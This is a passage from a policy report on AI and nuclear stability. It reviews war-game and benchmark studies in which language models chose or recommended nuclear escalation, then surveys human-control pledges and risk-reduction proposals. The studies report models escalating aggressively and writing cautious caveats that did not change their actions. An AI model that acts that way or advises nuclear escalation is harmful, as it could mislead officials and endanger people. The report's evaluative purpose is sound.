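| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 11 of 14 | 1 |
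| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 9 of 14 | 2 |

Only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of a rule that sometimes replaced a leader's choice with a more extreme one, to simulate accidents and unauthorised acts. In one case, GPT-5.2 had ordered nuclear strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and the rule turned them into a full exchange. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of such an accident. Payne chose those figures, so they are not evidence of how often real accidents happen.

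In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost every game against the other models when there was no deadline, but it used nuclear weapons every time it knew that the game would end on a certain turn. This looks like the "use it or lose it" reasoning that Kroenig and Massa reject and that the human players in Schneider's hacking game did not show. But Payne's deadlines limited the number of turns, not the time a model had to think, so they did not test a ten-minute decision. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate their effects.

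None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Payne finds this alarming, but the game's rules help explain it. On each turn, the side that acted more aggressively generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. The models could see the results of earlier turns, so some of their apparent recklessness may have been good play. Payne also concludes that the side more willing to escalate gains an advantage, but the scoring more or less guaranteed that result, so it is hard to treat it as a discovery.

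The models' written reasoning is more relevant to their use as advisers. Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" but threatened an all-out nuclear attack on the same turn. Gemini noted that its opponent's empty threats might hide a real strike, but it predicted only another threat, and the opponent then struck. These caveats had little visible effect on the models' decisions, though a human reader might take them as a sign of careful judgement.

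### Asking the same question five times

The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, published in August 2026 by researchers at CSIS and the company Scale AI, tests what AI models recommend rather than having them play out a war. Jensen and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about whether to escalate a crisis and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight models, for about 380,000 responses.

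In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or a nuclear strike. Each model recommended a nuclear strike in fewer than 2% of its responses, and Claude never did. The share of responses recommending either a nuclear threat or a nuclear strike ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM.

The answers were unstable:

| Model | Same answer in all five runs | Nuclear option in some runs but not others |
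|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

Jensen and colleagues used a setting that lets models vary their answers and shuffled the options each time, so some of the disagreement between answers came from the test's design. A government could choose a setting that makes answers more repeatable, but this would only hide how close the model was to giving a different answer. Consistency also does not make a model safe, since Gemini was the most consistent model and recommended nuclear strikes most often.

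Instability in a model's answers matters more when many people use the same tool. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, and ten analysts each ask it once. There is an 89% chance that at least one of them will get that recommendation. If only the most striking answer reaches a commander, the commander will think the model recommends threats more often than it does.

### How far the wording changes the answer

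The country a model was advising strongly affected how often it recommended a nuclear threat or strike. Averaged over all eight models, the share of responses that did so was 31% for North Korea and about 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some countries do threaten early nuclear use. Telling the models that the country's survival was at stake and raising a strategic nuclear strike as an option had a smaller effect. It increased the share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT and GLM, with no clear change for the other five. Jensen and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

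GPT-5.2 took part in both 2026 experiments. It used nuclear weapons in nine of its 14 appearances as a leader in Payne's simulation, but recommended a nuclear strike in fewer than 2% of its responses as an adviser in the benchmark. The two figures are not directly comparable, since a game offers many chances to use nuclear weapons and the opponent may use them first. But the gap is so wide that neither can be used to predict how GPT-5.2 would behave in general, and the task and its rules affect the result at least as much as the choice of model does.

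Neither experiment studied advice as leaders would receive it. Payne's models gave orders that nobody could overrule, while the benchmark's models made recommendations that nobody read. The danger from an AI adviser depends on whether a tired official with only a few minutes to decide would follow its advice, ask for a second opinion or ignore it, and only an experiment with people could show that. The benchmark also has no human baseline, so nobody knows whether eight experts would have agreed with each other more often than the eight models did. Newer, more capable models are now available and may behave differently.

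The experiments also leave the first step of the four-step chain largely untested. Payne varied the opponents, the type of crisis and the deadline, while Jensen and colleagues varied the country and the wording. Neither tried to isolate the effect of an attack on a dual-use warning system. Schneider's follow-up war game comes closest, since it varied the structure of early-warning networks, but it used human players. Researchers could easily extend the benchmark with pairs of prompts that are identical except that in one the enemy has just blinded the warning satellites, and see whether the models become more willing to recommend nuclear threats. A harder and more useful test would give officers a doubtful radar alarm after such an attack, with and without software to assess it.

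Experiments with chatbots may matter less to nuclear command, for now, than the tools the Pentagon is buying for other purposes. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026), the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp wrote that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating instead on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear projects continued, such as protecting nuclear command from hackers. Scharre and Depp also saw modest progress on human control, citing China's agreement with the United States in November 2024, a step they had called for. A machine with launch authority therefore looks like a distant worry in the United States, but AI is spreading fastest in the conventional systems where Shanahan thinks its influence on nuclear decisions would be hardest to notice.

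## Agreements and proposals to protect nuclear command

Governments have found it easiest to agree about the danger of a machine launching nuclear weapons by itself, which looks like the most distant danger. They have agreed on far less to protect the satellites, radars and networks that a person would rely on to decide whether to launch.

### Promises of human control

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the defence law for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decision.

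The Arms Control Association has collected these and other commitments. Some cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while others also cover the information a leader relies on to make it.

| Commitment | What people are supposed to control | Does it cover the warning? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | All actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Yes |
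| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US defence law, fiscal year 2025 | Carrying out the president's decision | Not directly |
| China's white paper, November 2025 | "All relevant weapons systems" | Unclear |
| India, February 2026 | Decisions about nuclear weapons | No |
| United States, May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decision | Yes |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | Military decisions that use AI | Unclear |

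The newest pledge comes from the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it to CNBC on 20 November, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him more fully, as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

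This goes further than the 2024 statement, because it would presumably cover a conventional strike on a warning satellite as well as a nuclear launch. But it is one official's summary on television, and neither government has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). An officer might also approve such a strike without knowing that the satellite watched for nuclear missiles. Trump and Xi had agreed in September to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), and their officials could use it to settle these details.

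These promises act mainly on the third step of the four-step chain, because they rule out an automatic launch of the kind North Korea threatens in its law. They are easy for leaders to make, since few want a computer to control their nuclear weapons. They are also nearly impossible to verify, because satellites cannot show whether a launch procedure requires a person's approval, and programmers could remove that requirement without anyone outside noticing.

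Russia objects to putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define it. This argument may be an excuse, but the phrase is vague. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear states on how to put the principle into practice.

### Why a human decision is not enough

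A president could order a launch because of a convincing false warning without breaking any promise to keep the decision under human control. War on the Rocks makes this point in arguing that preventing an AI from seizing nuclear weapons does little to reduce the real risk of an unintended launch.

According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, the phrase "human in the loop" used to mean that people checked the warning data and dealt with technical faults, as well as deciding whether to launch. In 1979 and 1980, the people checking the data caught the errors long before a president had to decide anything. A pledge that covers only the launch decision would let a government replace everyone who checks the data with software.

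Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the "broad political principle" of human control into "operational safeguards". The false alarms suggest some possible safeguards. Rules could require officers to look at each sensor's report as well as any merged score. A warning could count as confirmed only when infrared satellites and radar agree. Any summary for the president could state which parts came from AI, as Shanahan has proposed.

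Rules like these would act on the fourth step by giving people a better chance of catching a false alarm. They would also need to cover damaged sensors. Officers need to know in advance whether to treat the confirmation as missing or go ahead without it if an enemy destroys the radars.

Checking that a rival follows such rules would mean inspecting its most secret command posts. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) presents agreements on AI as more promising than most other kinds. It notes that much military AI comes from private companies, and that their standards and testing methods are partly public, which makes them easier to refer to in an agreement than those of a classified programme. It also predicts that armed forces will adopt AI slowly enough for an agreement reached now to stay relevant for years.

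In June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to speed up its adoption of advanced AI while keeping the systems controllable, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of Strategic Command as saying in March that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission. Rules for testing AI will be harder to agree on once each side depends on software it does not want to show the other.

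### Restraint in war plans

The simplest measure Acton proposed in 2019 was to make officers aware of the danger. An officer choosing targets might leave a radar alone if he or she knew that it also watches for nuclear missiles. If a radar were hit, officers on the side that lost it would know that the enemy might have had a conventional reason to attack it, and might be less inclined to fear a disarming strike. Acton suggested giving the job of raising awareness to a senior official, such as the US under secretary of defence for policy.

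States can exercise this restraint without a treaty, and each benefits from its own caution. But war plans are secret, so rivals cannot see the restraint and are not reassured by it.

Restraint also has military disadvantages, and commanders who expect heavy losses will resist giving up useful targets. NATO keeps few troops in the Baltic states and relies on reinforcing them quickly. Acton thought that in a war this would probably lead the United States to strike deep inside Russia, including at command systems, to gain time for reinforcements to arrive. Stationing more troops there would reduce the need for such strikes, but Russia would see the troops as a provocation and somebody would have to pay for them.

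Knowing that a system is part of nuclear command may not be enough to stop people from attacking it. In the second scenario of Schneider's war game, most teams with an exploit used it even though they knew the target was the enemy's nuclear command. Few of the players were nuclear experts, so real planners might be more careful.

Rivals could also tell each other which attacks they would find most alarming. In the Global Challenges Foundation's *Multi-domain escalation risk*, the nuclear researcher Wilfred Wan proposes this along with hotlines and advance notice of military activities. He thinks the debate has focused too narrowly on AI inside nuclear command and neglected the wider mixing of nuclear and conventional missions.

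The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1971 by agreeing to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement has no expiry date, but China is not a party to it. The Atlantic Council notes that Beijing has avoided arms control talks and may see value in leaving its red lines uncertain. A list of the most important radars would also help an enemy plan a disarming strike. Hotlines work only if someone answers, and by India's own account its officer did not answer when Pakistan first called on 10 May 2025.

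### More backups, or separate systems?

A state with spare satellites, radars and communications loses less when an enemy destroys one of them. It has less reason to fear that it is losing its ability to detect an attack, and its officers can still check an alarm against a second source. Backups therefore reduce the danger at the second and fourth steps, and they may also discourage an enemy from attacking these systems because the attack would achieve less.

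A government can add sensors without negotiating. The main resistance comes from whoever controls the budget, although rivals may object too. More American sensors would make a false alarm less dangerous, but Beijing would worry that they could help find Chinese mobile missiles.

A more ambitious proposal is to separate nuclear systems from conventional ones. The United States could build satellites that warn only of nuclear attack, and use others to support conventional war. Russia and China would then have no conventional reason to attack the warning satellites, which would remove the first step toward a mistaken nuclear launch.

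Kroenig and Massa suggest that entanglement makes attackers more careful. If they are right, putting nuclear command on separate satellites would leave the conventional satellites, and the forces that use them, less protected. It would also show an enemy which satellites to destroy at the start of a nuclear war, one of the dangers in Schneider's theory of networks.

Both points have good replies. Shared use did not protect Armavir, although Russian doctrine allowed a nuclear response to attacks on such sites. An attacker may not know that a system is shared, or may not believe the threat. Where entanglement does deter an attack, it does so by making the attack more dangerous for everyone if deterrence fails. An enemy planning a disarming strike would want to destroy the warning satellites whether or not they were shared, so it would learn less from separation than the objection implies.

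The next table uses invented numbers to show what the disagreement depends on. When nuclear and conventional forces use separate satellites, the attacker is more willing to attack the conventional ones because it no longer fears a nuclear response. An attack on the nuclear ones is rare but much more alarming.

| | Chance of attack during a war | Chance that an attack leads to a launch by mistake | Combined risk |
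|---|---|---|---|
| Shared satellites | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Separate conventional satellites | 60% | 0.01% | 0.006% |
| Separate nuclear satellites | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |

Separation cuts the total risk from 0.2% to about 0.11%. But the benefit would disappear if the chance of an attack on the nuclear satellites were 2% instead of 1%.

That chance depends on whether the enemy believes the satellites are separate, and their separation is very hard to prove. An infrared satellite that can detect the launch of a nuclear missile can also detect the launch of a conventional one. The United States could promise never to pass reports of conventional launches to its missile defences in Europe or Asia, but Russia and China could not check whether it kept that promise.

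An opponent's new weapons can also undo the separation. Acton gives the example of conventionally armed long-range gliding missiles, which ground radars mostly cannot detect. If the United States deployed them, Russian and perhaps Chinese warning satellites would become the best way to detect a conventional attack. Washington would then have a new reason to attack those satellites, even though neither Russia nor China had changed them.

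The Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems further rather than separating them. The Arms Control Association warns that a state might then read a cyberattack on the conventional part as a threat to its nuclear arsenal. Golden Dome, the larger American air and missile defence that Trump announced in 2025, will probably also give the warning sensors more conventional work. Backups are the better investment for now, because they help even if an enemy doesn't believe what it is told about them.

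### Limits on anti-satellite weapons and hacking

The most important American warning and communications satellites fly either about 36,000 kilometres up or on long, looping orbits. Acton has proposed an agreement not to test anti-satellite weapons above a certain altitude. Commanders would have less confidence in a weapon that nobody had tested at that height, and so less reason to plan an attack with it. An article in Defense One (2021) argued that the United States, China and Russia share an interest in the safety of one another's high-altitude satellites, since destroying one even by accident could turn a conventional war nuclear.

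Other countries can easily detect a rocket launch, but they cannot always tell its purpose. In 2013 China launched a rocket to a great height and called it a scientific mission, but American officials suspected a weapons test. A limit on tests would also do little about lasers, jamming or satellites that can manoeuvre close to others. In October 2026 a Russian satellite spent several days near a radar-imaging satellite owned by the American arm of ICEYE, a Finnish company, sometimes only a few kilometres away. *The myth of the space Pearl Harbor* (Gilbert, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) reports that the company tracking the approach could not establish hostile intent. A rule about minimum distances might be easier to enforce than a rule about weapons, because trackers can measure distance.

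The United States, China and Russia would each have something to lose from strict limits. On 14 September 2026, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink announced that the United States already had weapons in orbit, but would not say what kind or how many. O'Meara (2026) notes in *The U.S. Has Weapons in Space. Now What?* that the announcement raised fears of a new arms race with China and Russia. A limit is also harder to negotiate now, because Washington would have to disclose enough about the weapons to show that it was complying.

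Acton also proposes a joint norm against any cyber interference with command systems. The norm would discourage such interference, and it might also calm a state that found foreign code in its nuclear network, because the state could hope the code was there by mistake. But a victim often cannot tell who planted the code, and a rival cannot prove that it has given up an exploit without revealing it.

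Intelligence agencies would resist a cyber norm most. If it banned spying as well as sabotage, it could remove evidence of a rival's intentions that would have prevented a panic. Entanglement also makes the norm harder to define. If nuclear orders travel over an ordinary military network, protecting them would put much of the enemy's conventional communications off limits, and few commanders would accept that. Acton concedes that both the test limit and the cyber norm would be very hard to define and carry out. American and Chinese experts have at least discussed cyber risks to nuclear command, in an unofficial dialogue that the Carnegie Endowment took part in.

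### Fail-safe reviews

States can take some measures without a rival's cooperation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for every nuclear state to carry out fail-safe reviews, which are regular, independent examinations of how accidents, mistakes or unauthorised acts could lead to nuclear use. Such reviews act on the fourth step. A good review before June 1980 might have questioned NORAD's practice of testing its lines with blank attack warnings.

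AI makes these reviews harder. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, notes that earlier reviewers could assume that equipment mostly behaved as designed and that engineers could test it properly. It also worries that advanced AI developers generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear officials do not understand advanced AI. It wants reviewers to examine the AI used in intelligence, targeting and cyber operations as well as the launch system, because AI in those areas also affects how leaders interpret a warning.

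A peacetime review could miss what happens when sensors are under attack, unless the reviewers run exercises in which some sensors no longer work. Military organisations may also resist letting outsiders examine their most secret equipment, and a truly independent review in Russia or China is hard to imagine. Other governments could not check the results, but they would not need to, because they would be safer if a rival fixed its faults, whether or not it told them.

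### Giving up launch on warning

Giving up launch on warning breaks the chain at the third step, more directly than any other proposal. It also makes the first two steps less dangerous, because a state prepared to ride out an attack loses less when an enemy destroys a warning satellite.

The United States is better placed than most nuclear-armed states to give up the option of launching its silo missiles before an attack destroys them. Those missiles carry about 400 warheads, less than a quarter of those it deploys, and its submarines at sea would survive an attack on the silos. Relying less on the option, or adopting Winnefeld's delayed launch order, would instead keep some of the deterrent value of a quick response.

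No one could verify a promise to give up launch on warning, and a president could reverse it with a single order as long as the missiles stayed ready to fire. Storing warheads away from their missiles would be easier to check, but it would give a state a reason to assemble its weapons early in a crisis, as it does Pakistan. The other side might take this as preparation to strike first.

The people responsible for silo missiles would resist giving up launch on warning, as they have since the 1970s. So would Russia, whose doctrine in effect permits it, and China, which is building the ability to do it. A government that gave up launch on warning while still fearing for its leaders might turn to pre-delegation, which would replace one danger with another. To avoid this, it would first need to protect its leaders and its links to the weapons that would survive an attack.

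### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. Perry World House blames the failure to extend it largely on the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's build-up. The treaty had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It also barred each side from interfering with the satellites and other technical means the other used to check compliance. It was never clear whether this protected satellites used mainly for early warning.

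The expiry of New START changed less in practice than in law, because Russia had already suspended inspections and data exchanges in 2023. The end of the treaty's cap on deployed warheads may matter more. Aiming two warheads at each of China's new silos would have used about two-fifths of the warheads the United States could deploy under the treaty, but would use only about a fifth if it now deployed 3,000. An American increase meant to match Russia and China together would therefore give Beijing another reason to fear a disarming strike and to launch on warning.

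Diplomacy has produced little since then. In May 2026 the five-yearly conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, ended without an agreed document. On 19 November Xi, Putin and Trump reaffirmed in Shenzhen that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI, satellites or nuclear command.

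In *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) note that the declaration gives no date for the dialogue and that China has long resisted formal nuclear talks because its arsenal is much smaller. The day before, the Nuclear Threat Initiative had written in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) that a commitment by the leaders, with clear instructions to begin expert talks, would be a significant result. The leaders made the commitment but published no instructions.

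In his September 2026 agenda, Zhao sees little prospect of arms control agreements soon. He asks Beijing and Washington to align their own policies with their stated aim of preventing nuclear war. His recommendations cover six areas, among them no-first-use pledges, missile defence and outer space, and include more openness, clearer signals and restraint.

Zhao worries most that each government considers its own policy defensive and the other's aggressive. Chinese analysts generally judge a nuclear strategy by whether it uses nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats and whether it aims to win a nuclear war. The American threat in 2018 to answer attacks on warning satellites with nuclear weapons looks aggressive by the first standard, although Washington meant it to protect those satellites. American strategists expect China to threaten nuclear use if it is losing a conventional war, and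 many do not believe its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

Acton reached a similar conclusion in 2019, judging that measures a state can take alone were the most promising. Perry World House puts more hope in agreements about AI, because concern about AI has already produced some cooperation when ordinary arms control has not. Such agreements are probably easier to reach, but mainly because they require so little. Trump and Xi could promise human control without giving up any weapons, targets or warning time. Protecting the satellites would require their armed forces to give up attacks they may be counting on.
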